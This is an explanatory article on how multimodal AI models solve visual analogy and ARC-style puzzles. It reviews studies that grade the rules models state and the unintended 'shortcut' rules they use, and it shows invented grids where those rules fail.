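# Shortcut Reasoning by Multimodal Models on Visual Analogy Puzzles

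## Visual analogy puzzles and what counts as a shortcut

A visual analogy puzzle shows how one picture turns into another, or how a pattern runs across several pictures, and the solver must apply the same relation to a new case. Psychologists have long used such puzzles to test human reasoning, and AI researchers now give them to large multimodal models (also called vision-language models), which take both images and text as input. The relation changes from puzzle to puzzle, so in principle a solver has to work it out from the few examples shown. A solver takes a shortcut when it relies instead on a simpler feature of the pictures that happens to point to the same answer, so a right answer does not guarantee that the solver worked out the relation.

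### Puzzle formats

The simplest format is "A is to B as C is to what?", usually written A:B::C:?. *CARV* (Du, Zou and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of such puzzles for multimodal models, describes each picture as a list of properties with values, such as the number of items, the colour of the furniture and where the items stand. A change in one property is a pair such as (colour, wood → red), and T(A, B) is the set of all changes between pictures A and B. The right answer is the picture D for which T(C, D) = T(A, B). If a wooden table turns red between A and B and nothing else changes, and C shows two bottles on a wooden chair, then D shows two bottles on a red chair. The models receive images but answer with a caption of the missing picture, so the benchmark does not test their ability to draw.

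Matrix puzzles go back to Raven's Progressive Matrices, a human intelligence test from 1938. The solver sees a grid of panels, typically three by three, with the last panel missing. Shapes, numbers or shadings vary along the rows and columns according to some rule, and the solver picks the missing panel from a set of options. The wrong options are called distractors.

The third format comes from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019 and which is now called ARC-AGI-1. An ARC task contains a few demonstrations, each a coloured grid next to a transformed version of it, and then a test grid that the solver must transform by the same rule. Grids range from 1×1 to 30×30 cells, and each cell has one of ten colours. The solver must produce the whole output grid, with no options to choose from, and a single wrong cell makes the answer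 wrong. Researchers call it in-context learning when a model learns the rule from demonstrations in its prompt, with no change to its weights.

Many ARC tasks are hard even for people. More important here, a solver that gets one counting task right may have found the answer without counting. *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell, 2023) addresses both problems with a simpler set of tasks built around 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "same and different". Each concept has ten handmade tasks with three test grids each, for a total of 480 test items. The tasks on sameness include keeping only the objects that share a shape, keeping only the lines that share an orientation, and comparing the two halves of a grid. A solver that handles most of this range probably has some grasp of the concept. With three guesses per item, people solved between 83% and 97% of the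 items in each concept group, while GPT-4, working from text, solved between 3% and 33%.

### Images and text encodings

Researchers can give a multimodal model an ARC task as an image or as text, with each grid written as rows of digits that stand for colours (0 for black, 1 for blue, 2 for red and so on up to 9). *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) notes that nearly all published ARC evaluations use the text version. The study tested models on the ConceptARC items with both inputs, and accuracy was much higher with text. OpenAI's o3, which generates a long stretch of reasoning before it answers, got 77.1% of the items right from text and 5.6% from images, at the same reasoning effort and without programming tools. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 60.2% to 5.2%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 66.0% to 4.2%.

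The two inputs also make different shortcuts available. A text encoding gives the size of the grid and the position of every cell exactly, so the model doesn't have to work them out visually. But digits have an order and are odd or even, while colours have neither property. If red is encoded as 2 and yellow as 4, a solver can build a rule on red being "less than" yellow, even though Chollet's puzzles use colours only as labels. Images largely remove this shortcut, but they require the model to read the grid visually. In the study by Beger and colleagues, models that saw images still had to write their answers as grids of digits, whereas the human participants used a visual editor and worked from pictures throughout.

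### What makes a rule a shortcut

An invented puzzle shows the problem. Here are its two demonstrations in text encoding, with 0 as the background:

```
Demonstration 1              Demonstration 2
0 2 2 0      0 5 5 0         0 0 1 0      0 0 5 0
0 0 0 0  ->  0 0 0 0         0 0 1 0  ->  0 0 5 0
4 0 0 0      4 0 0 0         0 0 0 0      0 0 0 0
4 0 0 0      4 0 0 0         3 3 3 0      3 3 3 0
```

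The designer had a spatial relation in mind: the topmost object turns grey (5). In both demonstrations, however, the topmost object also has the lowest colour number, 2 against 4 and then 1 against 3. "Turn the object with the lowest number grey" therefore fits everything on show. So does "turn grey whatever touches the upper edge", and so does "turn every colour below 3 grey". Now take two test items:

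```
Test item A      Test item B
0 3 0 0          0 8 0 0
0 3 0 0          0 8 0 0
0 0 0 0          0 0 0 0
8 8 0 0          2 2 0 0
```

On item A, the topmost object is green (3) and the other is cyan (8). The topmost rule and the lowest-number rule both turn the green object grey, so a grader who sees only the output cannot tell which rule the solver used. On item B, the cyan object is on top and the red object (2) is at the bottom. The topmost rule turns the cyan object grey, while the lowest-number rule turns the red object grey.

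Let r\* be the intended relation, a function from input grids to output grids, and let (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ) be the demonstrations. A rule r fits the demonstrations if r(xᵢ) = yᵢ for every i. In general, a shortcut is a rule that fits the demonstrations but gives r(x) ≠ r\*(x) for some other grid x to which the intended relation applies. Output accuracy is the share of test items t for which the solver's output equals r\*(t), so a solver that uses a shortcut r is marked correct on every item where r(t) = r\*(t).

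No finite set of demonstrations removes the problem, because there is always another rule that matches all of them and gives a different result on the next grid. An extra demonstration can still rule out some candidates. Adding item B to the puzzle above, with its answer, would eliminate the lowest-number rule but not the rule about the upper edge. An A:B::C:? puzzle is especially vulnerable because it offers only one demonstration. In multiple-choice puzzles, the options can also provide a shortcut. If a designer makes each distractor by altering one detail of the right answer, the right answer may be the option that most resembles the rest, and a solver could pick it without looking at the matrix.

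Some rules look strange but never go wrong. "Scan down from the first row until you meet a coloured cell, then turn everything connected to it grey" gives the same output as the topmost rule on every grid with a single highest object. By the definition above, it is an odd way of stating the intended relation, not a shortcut. Beger and colleagues classify rules somewhat differently. They asked models to state their rules in words, and they label a rule "correct-unintended" if it fits all the demonstrations without capturing the intended abstraction. That is a human judgement about concepts, so the scanning rule might receive the label even though it is not a shortcut. Most correct-unintended rules, however, are probably shortcuts in the strict sense too.

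### Misreading, misapplying and remembering

Shortcuts are easy to confuse with other reasons a model's answer might not match the intended relation. Suppose a model sees test item B as an image, overlooks the cyan object, and turns the red object grey. The lowest-number rule would give the same answer, but the model may have applied the topmost rule to a grid it had misread. Beger and colleagues found errors of this sort, such as wrong grid sizes and misplaced objects, in about half of o3's gradable answers from images, even when it had programming tools. They warn that misreading a demonstration can also lead a model to state a rule that looks like a shortcut but results from bad perception.

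A model can also find the right rule but apply it incorrectly. For example, it might state that the topmost object turns grey but write a grid with a row missing. Du and colleagues mention two earlier image benchmarks, KiVA and VOILA, on which models had more trouble applying a relation than identifying it. In ConceptARC, the size of the answer seems to affect accuracy. "Count" tasks often need only a short row of cells as output, and on those o3 scored 80% from text, compared with 61% for people. "Clean up" tasks require the solver to delete stray cells and reproduce everything else, and on those o3 scored 46.7%, compared with 89% for people. Having to copy large grids is one likely reason, but not the only one, since "clean up" was also among the concepts on which models most often stated unintended rules.

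To find the step at which an answer went wrong, Du and colleagues had models solve their image puzzles in four stages: describe the pictures, break each difference down into changes of single properties, combine the changes from two pairs of pictures, and apply the result to the new picture. A second model, GPT-5.1, marked the first stage that failed. Open-source models tended to fail first at describing the pictures, and commercial models at breaking down the differences. GPT-5.1's labels matched a human's in 82% of a 120-case sample, which makes them reliable enough to show broad patterns but less reliable for any single case.

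Unlike these shortcuts, memorization requires no rule at all. Chollet put 800 of his 1,000 tasks online, and ConceptARC is free to download, so either set may have ended up in a model's training data along with the answers. A model that had memorized the answer to item A would get it right but could not solve item B. Its results would look much like those of a model using the lowest-number rule. Telling the two apart takes a new item on which that rule still gives the right answer, since only the model using the rule would solve it. Training on many puzzles of the same type may also teach a model habits that suit the format, such as attending to the digits, even if the model has never seen the particular puzzle.

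### Performance and competence

Psychologists would describe the gap in all these cases as one between performance and competence. Performance is what a subject observably does, such as a score on a test, and competence is the underlying ability the test is supposed to measure. Beger and colleagues apply the distinction to ARC-style puzzles and argue that a model can show either one without the other. A shortcut produces performance without the matching competence. A model may also have the relation right but score nothing because it misread the image or made a mistake in the output grid. Their results suggest that output accuracy overstates the models' competence when the input is text and understates it when the input is an image.

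Deep-learning programs surpassed human accuracy on RAVEN, a large computer-generated set of simplified Raven-style matrix puzzles. In earlier work that Moskvichev and colleagues describe, researchers then tested such programs on systematic variations of the same concepts and found evidence that they had not learned the concepts in a form that carried over. The original scores were genuine, but they were a poor guide to how the programs would do on slightly different puzzles.

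### Is an unintended rule a mistake?

The lowest-number rule is arguably not an error, since it fits both demonstrations. Nobody told the solver that height matters and numbers do not, and a person who saw only the digits might well have chosen the same rule. Beger and colleagues concede much of this. They do not count correct-unintended rules as incorrect, and they acknowledge that nobody has tested people on the text encoding. They also note that an unhumanlike pattern is sometimes what one wants from an AI system, for instance when studying protein sequences.

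The reply depends on assumptions that ARC's designer, Chollet, stated in advance. He built the tasks on "core knowledge", a small set of notions that people seem to have from birth or soon after. Moskvichev and colleagues list the ones he assumed: the world divides into objects, small quantities can be compared, and shapes have basic geometric properties such as symmetry and containment. He also assumed a preference for simplicity, so a simple combination of these notions that fits the demonstrations counts as a better description than a complicated one. Under these assumptions, the invented puzzle has a best answer, because height is a permitted notion and the order of the colour codes, which are arbitrary, is not.

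The list of permitted notions rules out "lowest number", but the preference for simplicity does not. "Lowest number" is as short a description as "topmost", and may even be more obvious to a solver that receives only digits. A model may never have been given the list. Beger and colleagues, for example, told models in their image prompt that a single rule describes the transformations, but did not specify what kind of rule. The objection is therefore a fair defence of the model, which did nothing unreasonable with what it had, but not of the score. People cite ARC results as evidence of humanlike abstraction, and a solver that ranks colour codes is not showing any.

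### High scores and hidden rules

The question was less pressing when scores were low. The winner of the first ARC competition, in 2020, solved 21% of the hidden tasks, and the best entry in the 2024 competition reached about 54%. Soon afterwards, a preview version of o3 scored 76% at low reasoning effort and 88% at high effort on a separate test set. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that by July 2026 Claude Opus 5 had scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 90.4% on its harder successor, ARC-AGI-2. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, from September 2026, reports a score of 98.5% for that model on ARC-AGI-1. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmarks, uses the digit encoding to evaluate models on both, so high scores are little evidence of how well a model reasons from pictures.

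Some newer figures come from ARC-AGI-3 and don't bear on visual analogies, because the test replaces the grids and demonstrations with interactive games whose rules the player has to discover. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains that its results can't be compared with those of the earlier sets because it scores the number of actions a player needs. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% with the standard supporting software and 99.9% with software that preserves its reasoning between requests.

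Very different systems can get similar scores on ARC-AGI-1. The IT company Cognizant reports in *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) that a model with only 75 million parameters, trained from scratch on ARC data, solved about 76% of the public evaluation tasks with two attempts at each. That nearly equals the o3 preview's low-effort result, although the two were tested on different task sets and the smaller model had none of o3's broad training. The score doesn't show whether the smaller model learned the intended relations, regularities peculiar to ARC's grids, or a mixture of both. The same is true of the models that score near 100%. When researchers checked the rules o3 stated for ConceptARC tasks presented as text, about 27% of its correct answers came with a rule other than the intended one.

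## Asking models to state the rule they followed

One way to find out which rule a model used is to ask it. In *Do AI Models Perform Human-Like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?* (2025), Beger and colleagues did this for all 480 ConceptARC items, with both text and image inputs, and people graded the rules separately from the output grids. A stated rule can expose a shortcut behind a correct grid, but only if the model followed that rule.

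### How the study worked

The model received each item in a fresh prompt and had one attempt. It returned a short structured answer that gave the rule first and then the grid. The text prompt was the one ARC Prize had used to test the o3 preview. In the image version, one picture showed the demonstrations and another showed the test grid.

The team graded rules from o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Besides the input, they varied how much the models could reason before answering and whether the models could write and run Python code. They used o3's "low" and "medium" effort settings, but OpenAI does not publish how much reasoning each involves. They gave Claude and Gemini a reasoning budget of 16,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) to roughly match o3's medium setting. The main results are for medium effort with Python.

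Graders compared each rule with the one the ConceptARC designers had written down and labelled it "correct-intended", "correct-unintended" or, if it failed on the demonstrations, "incorrect". In one task, the solver has to extract a shape from a patterned background. A human participant gave the intended rule, which is to take the shape off the background and use it as the answer. Given the task as text, o3 proposed finding the one colour missing from both the first row and the first column, and cropping the grid around it. That works on every demonstration but doesn't use the idea of an object, so the graders marked it correct-unintended. Given images, o3 proposed cropping around a closed loop one cell thick and recolouring the rest of the crop, which the graders marked incorrect.

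One team member graded each rule, a second reviewed the grade, and the team discussed any doubtful cases. To see how much the labels depended on the grader, four annotators independently graded the same 192 rules: one each from o3, Claude, Gemini and a human participant for 48 items. On average, two annotators gave the same label to 84.8% of the rules. Some of this agreement would happen by luck, especially if one label is very common. Cohen's kappa corrects for that:

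κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, and pₑ is the agreement expected if both annotators assigned labels at their usual rates without reading the rules. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The mean kappa was 0.70. Given the observed agreement, this implies that chance agreement was roughly 49% and that the annotators exceeded it by about 36 of a possible 51 percentage points.

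A kappa of 0.70 is "substantial" agreement on Landis and Koch's scale, although they described their cut-offs as arbitrary, as *Reliability and validity of a nutrition and physical activity environmental self-assessment* notes. It is only moderate on McHugh's stricter scale, described in *Evaluating inter-rater reliability*. Two graders would disagree on about one rule in seven, so small differences between models mean little. The team also tried using language models as graders, but the results were not good enough.

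### Rules behind the text answers

Given the puzzles as text, with medium reasoning effort and Python, o3 got 75.6% of the grids right, Gemini 60.4% and Claude 55.0%. Human participants got 73% on their first attempt. The team also tested three multimodal models that do not reason at length before answering, and these did far worse. The best of them, GPT-4o, got 14.6% from text without Python.

About 27% of the correct grids from o3 and Gemini came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with 19% for Claude and 7% for people. These percentages leave out the wrong grids, where shortcuts also turn up. The study's published percentages are detailed enough to recover the number of items in each class:

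| Stated rule | o3: items (correct grids) | Claude: items (correct grids) | Gemini: items (correct grids) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | 275 (264) | 276 (212) | 221 (210) |
| Unintended | 137 (76) | 70 (25) | 105 (57) |
| Incorrect | 65 (23) | 102 (24) | 147 (23) |
| Not classified | 3 (0) | 32 (3) | 7 (0) |
| Total | 480 (363) | 480 (264) | 480 (290) |

o3 produced correct grids on 363 of 480 items (75.6%) and stated an unintended rule for 76 of them (20.9%). It also stated an unintended rule for 61 of its 117 wrong grids (52.1%). In total, it stated an unintended rule on 137 items (28.5%), and its grid was correct on 55% of those. When it stated the intended rule, its grid was correct 96% of the time.

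The unintended rules worked noticeably less often than the intended ones, so many of them were probably shortcuts in the strict sense rather than odd wordings of the intended rules. Difficulty could also explain the gap, since a hard item might lead a model both to state a strange rule and to produce an incorrect grid. For instance, in the concept group about shapes stacked on top of each other, unintended rules were especially common and o3's accuracy was only 53.3%.

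The table shows that o3 and Claude are about level at abstraction when judged by how often they stated the intended rule (275 and 276 items), even though o3 produced 99 more correct grids. About half of that lead came from o3 applying intended rules more reliably, and the other half from unintended rules that happened to give the right answer. Some of Claude's grids were marked wrong only because of their format, such as brackets around the rows. Counting these grids as correct raises its accuracy from 55.0% to 59.2%, and from 60.2% to 72.5% without Python.

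Accuracy was higher than the share of tasks where the model stated the intended rule by 18 percentage points for o3 and 14 points for Gemini. For Claude it was slightly lower, at 55.0% against 57.5%, because Claude more often stated the intended rule but produced a wrong grid than produced a correct grid without stating that rule. The claim that accuracy on text inputs overstates competence therefore fits o3 and Gemini better than Claude.

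### Rules behind the image answers

When the models saw images, all three stated the intended rule more often than they produced a correct grid:

| Model | Intended rule stated | Correct grid |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 40.0% | 29.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14.4% | 6.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23.5% | 5.8% |

These gaps are too large to be due to chance. For o3, the 95% confidence interval runs from 6.2 to 15.5 points, and the gaps for the other two models are also clearly above zero.

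In one ConceptARC task, the solver must remove the top and bottom objects and keep the rest. Given images, o3 stated the intended rule, which was to delete the highest and lowest coloured components, but produced the wrong grid. Misreading the image, especially the grid's size, often led to wrong answers. When o3 stated an intended rule from images, it produced a correct grid in 98 of 192 cases (51%), compared with 96% from text. Gemini did so in only 22 of 113 cases from images.

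o3's accuracy fell by 46 points from text to images, but its share of intended rules fell by only 17 points, so the accuracy gap greatly overstates how much worse it was at finding the rule. Claude's intended rules, by contrast, dropped from 57.5% of items to 14.4%. With images, it mostly failed to find the rule at all, perhaps because it had misread the demonstrations.

*Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (Mitchell, 2023) tested text-only and multimodal versions of GPT-4 on ConceptARC and concluded that a large gap remained between AI systems and people. Two years later, o3 had closed the gap in output accuracy when given text, but no model in the study by Beger and colleagues came close to people when given images.

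### Reasoning effort and Python tools

The team graded o3's rules at both effort levels, with and without Python. The percentages below are shares of all 480 items, calculated from the published figures as before.

| o3 setting | Text: correct grid | Text: intended rule | Text: unintended rule | Images: correct grid | Images: intended rule | Images: unintended rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
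| Low | 68.3% | 53.5% | 20.6% | 6.7% | 31.7% | 4.6% |
| Medium | 77.1% | 54.6% | 28.3% | 5.6% | 30.4% | 5.8% |
| Low, Python | 67.9% | 47.9% | 27.7% | 18.1% | 37.7% | 10.0% |
| Medium, Python | 75.6% | 57.3% | 28.5% | 29.2% | 40.0% | 18.5% |

With text, more reasoning raised o3's accuracy by about 8 or 9 points, with or without Python. Without Python, the share of intended rules barely changed, while the share of unintended rules rose by 8 points. The extra reasoning seems to have replaced rules that failed on the demonstrations with rules that fit them but were mostly unintended. With Python, however, the share of intended rules rose by 9 points. Each figure comes from a single run, so it is uncertain whether more reasoning brings o3 closer to the intended relation or just to some rule that fits.

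Python made little difference to o3's accuracy when it worked from text. It raised the accuracy of o4-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, from 70.8% to 77.7%, but lowered Claude's and Gemini's by between 5 and 6 percentage points each.

With images, more reasoning alone did not improve o3's accuracy, but Python at medium effort raised it from 5.6% to 29.2%. o4-mini improved from 8.1% to 25.0%, while Claude and Gemini gained less than 2 percentage points each. The models used computer-vision libraries to find the grid size, and at medium effort o3 and o4-mini spent most of their extra budget on running more code. Python mainly helped the models carry out the rule. At medium effort, only 15 of o3's 146 intended rules led to a correct grid without Python, compared with 98 of 192 with it.

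Python also tripled the share of unintended rules that o3 stated from images, from 5.8% to 18.5%, possibly because a program that reads an image cell by cell turns it into an array of numbers, much like the text encoding, and so brings back shortcuts that images would otherwise remove. This explanation is a guess, because a model that reads the grid more accurately will also find more rules that fit, both intended and unintended.

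### Do the stated rules describe what the models did?

A language model can give a plausible explanation that has nothing to do with how it reached its answer. To check for this, Beger and colleagues assessed whether each rule a model stated described the transformation in the grid it produced. With text, the rule and grid matched in 98.1% of cases for o3, 92.4% for Claude and 94.5% for Gemini. With images, the figures were 97.4%, 96.6% and 93.6%. The team excluded cases with missing or malformed grids or unclear rules. The graders must have made allowances for misreading and small slips, because when o3 stated the intended rule from images, its grid was wrong about half the time.

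A match between the stated rule and the model's grid does not prove that the model used that rule. In the invented puzzle of the previous section, the topmost rule and the lowest-number rule give the same grid on test item A. A model could pick the object with the lowest number but state the topmost rule, and the stated rule would still match its grid. The intended rule matches every correct grid, so when a model produces a correct grid and states the intended rule, this check cannot show whether it used a shortcut.

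Wrong grids are more informative about whether o3 followed the rule it stated. On 61 text items, o3 stated an unintended rule and produced a wrong grid. Its grid failed to match its stated rule on about nine text items in total, so, malformed grids aside, the stated rule must produce most of those 61 wrong grids. If o3 had solved the puzzle some other way and invented the rule afterwards, the invented rule would have had to fit the demonstrations and also reproduce o3's mistake. It's simpler to suppose that o3 followed the rule. This also makes careless copying on hard items a less likely explanation for the 55% success rate, although o3 may still take shortcuts mainly on hard items.

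The opposite error is also possible. A model that works with rows of digits might use the intended relation but describe it cell by cell, like the scanning rule in the previous section, and a grader could then mark the rule unintended. This may explain some of the 76 unintended rules that o3 gave with correct grids. The 23 correct grids that came with an incorrect rule are even harder to interpret. A rule that fails on the demonstrations may still work on the test grid by luck, or it may poorly describe a better rule that the model used. If only the 76 unintended rules are counted, the share of o3's correct grids that rest on something other than the intended relation falls from 27% to 21%.

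### The comparison with people

The human rules come from unpublished data that Moskvichev and colleagues collected for their original ConceptARC study. Participants recruited online explained their rules in words. Of the rules behind their correct grids, 3.2% were unintended and 4.1% were incorrect, which together give the 7% figure.

The graders could not classify another 18.8%, because the participant gave no rule or gave one too unclear to judge. If all of these cases involved a shortcut or a mistake, the human figure would be about 26%, almost the same as o3's. If shortcuts and mistakes were only as common here as among the rules the graders could classify, it would be about 9%. The lower figure seems more likely, since a person who has just solved a puzzle may not bother to explain it, but the data cannot confirm this. By contrast, when the models' grids were correct, they almost always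 gave a rule that the graders could classify.

The original study did not collect people's rules for wrong grids, so there is no way to tell how often people used unintended rules across all items, or how often those rules failed. Moskvichev and colleagues report that people who got an item wrong often still showed a grasp of the concept, so accuracy may understate human competence as well.

The difference in input is a more serious problem, since people worked from pictures and the models in the main comparison worked from digits. o3's image results offer a partial check. o3 gave an unintended or incorrect rule for 30% of its 140 correct grids from images, which is no better than its result from text and well above the 7% for people. But o3 had Python in that condition and could convert the images to numbers. Without Python it produced only 27 correct grids at medium effort and 32 at low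 effort, too few for a useful comparison.

The team also used a script to count words in the rules that accompanied correct grids, including the models' rules only when the input was text. People's rules more often contained words for objects, such as "shape" or "line", and the models' rules more often contained words for parts of the grid, such as "cell", "row" or "value". The count does not depend on how anyone graded the rules, but the researchers chose which words to count after reading the rules. The input could also explain much of the difference, because a solver shown rows of numbers has good reason to mention rows and values.

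At least one participant stated the intended rule for 476 of the 480 items, and o3 stated it for 412 in at least one of its text runs. The two figures are not directly comparable because the human one pools many more attempts. In its best single run, o3 stated the intended rule for only 275 items, so a model that states a shortcut for an item in one run may find the intended relation in another.

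### Repeated runs and newer models

To measure this variation, Beger and colleagues ran each model three times on 48 text items, at medium effort and without Python. The overall rates were steady. o3, for example, stated the intended rule in 59.9% of its answers and an unintended one in 31.7%, close to its results on the full set. The labels for individual items varied more. All three runs received the same label on only 54% of items for o3 and Claude, and 56% for Gemini.

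If the labels were independent of the item and followed o3's overall rates, all three would match about 25% of the time. The puzzle therefore influences the kind of rule o3 states but does not determine it. Some of the variation probably comes from the grading. Two annotators who read the same rule agreed 85% of the time, while the labels for two o3 runs on the same item agreed 68% of the time. The claim that o3 relies on shortcuts in roughly three out of ten ConceptARC items is therefore better supported than a claim that it relies on one in any particular puzzle.

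All three models date from 2025, and no published study appears to have had people sort newer models' stated rules in the same way. Beger and colleagues found that GPT-5.2's accuracy on ARC tasks fell when symbols replaced the digits, but they graded only its grids. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) tested recent open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, on 1,600 new text tasks built around the ConceptARC concepts. They scored the grids and examined the models' internal representations.

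The closest follow-up is *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026), by three members of the original team. *PotARCin* asked newer models to write the rule for each of 400 public ARC-AGI-1 tasks as a Python program. The models received the tasks as text and mostly ran at low reasoning effort. A computer then ran each program on the original examples and on hundreds of generated ones, so grading needed no human judgement.

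| Model | Correct grid | Correct program |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 84.2% | 73.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.1% | 79.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.6% | 66.8% |

All three models produced a correct grid more often than a correct program, by 10 to 21 points. Across the five models in the study, 84% of the failed programs ran but returned at least one wrong grid, so programs that didn't run explain only a small part of the gap. Some failed programs probably contain shortcuts that work on the demonstrations and break on new examples. Others may describe the right relation too narrowly or contain an ordinary bug, and an automatic score doesn't distinguish between these causes.

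## The kinds of shortcut found in models' stated rules

The rules that models state for ConceptARC puzzles can be shortcuts that still fit the demonstrations. Beger and colleagues describe six recurring types of these correct-unintended rules, with at least one example of each. Some rules belong to more than one type and others to none, and the study doesn't report how often each type occurs. The small grids and changed puzzles below are invented examples that show where each rule fails.

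### Colour numbers

One "above and below" task has a main colour and a second, out-of-place colour that spreads upwards. o3 received it as text and stated a rule that starts from the largest non-zero number in the grid and copies it upwards over the other colour. This fits because the out-of-place colour happens to have the higher number in both demonstrations. A simplified version shows how the rule fails:

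```
Rule works                        Rule fails
0 1 1 1 0      0 1 4 1 0          0 4 4 4 0
0 1 1 1 0  ->  0 1 4 1 0          0 4 4 4 0
0 1 4 1 0      0 1 4 1 0          0 4 1 4 0
0 1 1 1 0      0 1 1 1 0          0 4 4 4 0
```

In the grid on the right, the two colours are swapped. The intended relation extends the single 1 upwards. Under o3's rule, the 4 just below the 1 overwrites it, which leaves a solid block of 4s.

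Coincidences like this are common when there are few demonstrations. If a designer picks two colours at random for each demonstration, the chance that the out-of-place colour always has the higher number or always has the lower one is 2 × (1/2)ⁿ for n demonstrations. That is one in two for two demonstrations and one in four for three.

Models also stated rules based on whether a colour's number is odd or even. For example, "delete the odd numbers" fits when every object that stays is red (2) or yellow (4) and every object that disappears is blue (1) or green (3). The rule fails if an object that should stay is green. According to Beger and colleagues, number rules seemed especially common in tasks where a spatial relation determines which colour to select or overwrite.

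### Neighbouring cells

In an "inside and outside" task, what happens to each magenta cell depends on whether it lies inside another shape. Gemini 2.5 Pro, working from text, stated that a magenta cell turns black if it shares a side with a black area that reaches the edge of the grid. The rule fits because only the black area outside the closed shapes reaches the edge.

This rule is close to a mathematical definition of "outside", but it applies to individual cells rather than whole objects. If a solid 3×3 magenta square lies outside every other shape, its eight outer cells touch the black background and turn black, but the centre cell has only magenta neighbours, so it stays magenta. The rule would never make this mistake if every magenta object were a single cell. Whether it counts as a shortcut therefore depends on which grids the task is supposed to cover.

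o3 used neighbours differently in a "clean up" task, also given as text. It chose each cell's new colour by majority among the four cells that share a side with it. This removes stray single cells from a solid shape, but it also damages thin shapes. The last cell of a line one cell thick has three background neighbours and one neighbour from the line, so the line loses its ends. A 2×2 clump of noise inside a solid shape can survive, because each of its cells has two noisy neighbours and two clean ones.

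No fixed rule about neighbouring cells can identify the objects in every puzzle. Moskvichev and colleagues point out that even recognizing an object in an ARC grid can require context. Two touching patches of colour may be a single object in one puzzle and an object with noise on it in another.

### Long algorithms

Some rules are precise procedures that don't resemble the intended idea. In an "extract objects" task given as images, the solver has to isolate one copy of a repeating pattern. o3, which could run Python, proposed deleting the most common colour from each row, closing the gaps, and finding the shortest sequence that repeats to form the remaining row. It then did the same from top to bottom to find the shortest repeating block of rows.

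This produces the right output on every demonstration, but it fails if the object has a repeating pattern of its own. Here is what happens to one row that contains two copies of an object, with 0 as the background:

```
Object row "1 2":   0 1 2 0 1 2 0  ->  1 2 1 2  ->  1 2
Object row "2 2":   0 2 2 0 2 2 0  ->  2 2 2 2  ->  2
```

If the object is a solid 2×2 square, each row shrinks to a single 2. The two rows are then identical, so the procedure keeps only one, and the output is one cell instead of four. An object with a background-coloured hole would also come out wrong, because closing the gaps removes the hole.

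### Features that accompany the concept

A rule can also rely on a feature that usually occurs together with the concept. In a task about shapes stacked on top of each other, Claude Sonnet 4 identified the bottom shape as the colour with the lowest density. It worked from text and defined density as

density = number of visible cells / (height × width of the smallest rectangle around them)

The feature makes sense because the upper shapes hide part of the lower ones. Suppose one 4×4 square covers a 2×2 corner of another. The lower square has 12 visible cells in a 4×4 rectangle, for a density of 0.75, while the upper square has a density of 1. But if a five-cell plus sign lies on top of a 5×5 square, the plus sign has a density of 5/9 (about 0.56) and the square has a density of 20/25 (0.8), so Claude's rule would wrongly pick the plus sign as the bottom shape.

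The density rule also gives the right answer on the task's other test grids, so a perfect score on them would not reveal the shortcut.

*Investigating Abstraction Capabilities of the o3 Model Using Textual and Visual Modalities*, a poster by Beger, Fu and colleagues on the same project, gives another example. A human participant listed the colours in a picture from the outside to the inside, while o3 listed them from the most to the least frequent. These orders often agree for nested shapes because an outer ring is longer than an inner one. Three nested squares might have 24, 16 and 9 cells, from the outside in. But a 7×7 ring one cell thick has 24 cells, and a solid 5×5 square inside it has 25, so o3's rule would list the inner colour first. The poster does not specify whether o3 saw this task as text or as images, but a solver can count cells in either.

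A rule based on a stand-in feature sometimes gives the right answer even when it doesn't fit all the demonstrations. In the task of removing the top and bottom objects, o3 once proposed deleting every region that touches an edge of the grid. This rule fails on two of the three demonstrations, but o3's output grid was correct.

### One case per demonstration

A model can describe each demonstration separately instead of finding a general relation. In a "complete the shape" task, a grey template determines the finished coloured shape. o3's rule ignored the template and linked the final shape to the number of coloured cells in each demonstration. The rule is in effect a lookup table with an entry for each demonstration. The study does not specify which input it used for this example.

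Such a table has no entry for a test grid with a new number of coloured cells, and it gives the wrong answer when the number is familiar but the template has changed. An extra demonstration would rule out a particular table, but the model could add another entry and keep using a table. By contrast, a single well-chosen demonstration can contradict most other shortcuts.

o3's rule in this task also told the solver to delete the most frequent colour. That removes the grey template correctly, but only because grey is the most frequent colour in every demonstration. With a larger coloured shape and a smaller template, the rule would delete the shape.

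### Few plausible outputs

In some tasks, the demonstrations leave only a few outputs that seem possible. In one "horizontal and vertical" task, there seem to be two, a cyan line along the top or one down the right side. The orientation of the coloured shapes determines which is correct. When given text input, o3 based its choice only on whether the grid already contained a cyan cell (8). Adding or removing a cyan cell without turning the shapes would therefore change o3's answer but not the correct one.

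A rule that merely chooses between two options will be right about half the time. With k equally likely options, the chance of guessing one test grid correctly is 1/k, and the chance of guessing m independent grids correctly is (1/k)ᵐ. With two options and ConceptARC's three test grids, a guesser would get all three right one time in eight. A single correct grid is therefore weak evidence for a rule when there are only two options. It is stronger evidence when the grid is large and detailed, because a random guess would almost never reproduce it.

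### Where the unintended rules cluster

Models stated unintended rules much more often for some concepts than for others. To compare them, Beger and colleagues left out the rules that failed on the demonstrations and calculated

unintended share = unintended rules / (intended rules + unintended rules)

This makes text and images easier to compare, because far more rules failed when the models saw images.

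| Concept | Text | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Top and bottom in 3D | 70.59% | 62.50% |
| Clean up | 52.27% | 40% |
| Horizontal and vertical | 45.12% | 35.42% |
| Same and different | below 45.12% | 47.83% |
| Average | 29.82% | 27.0% |

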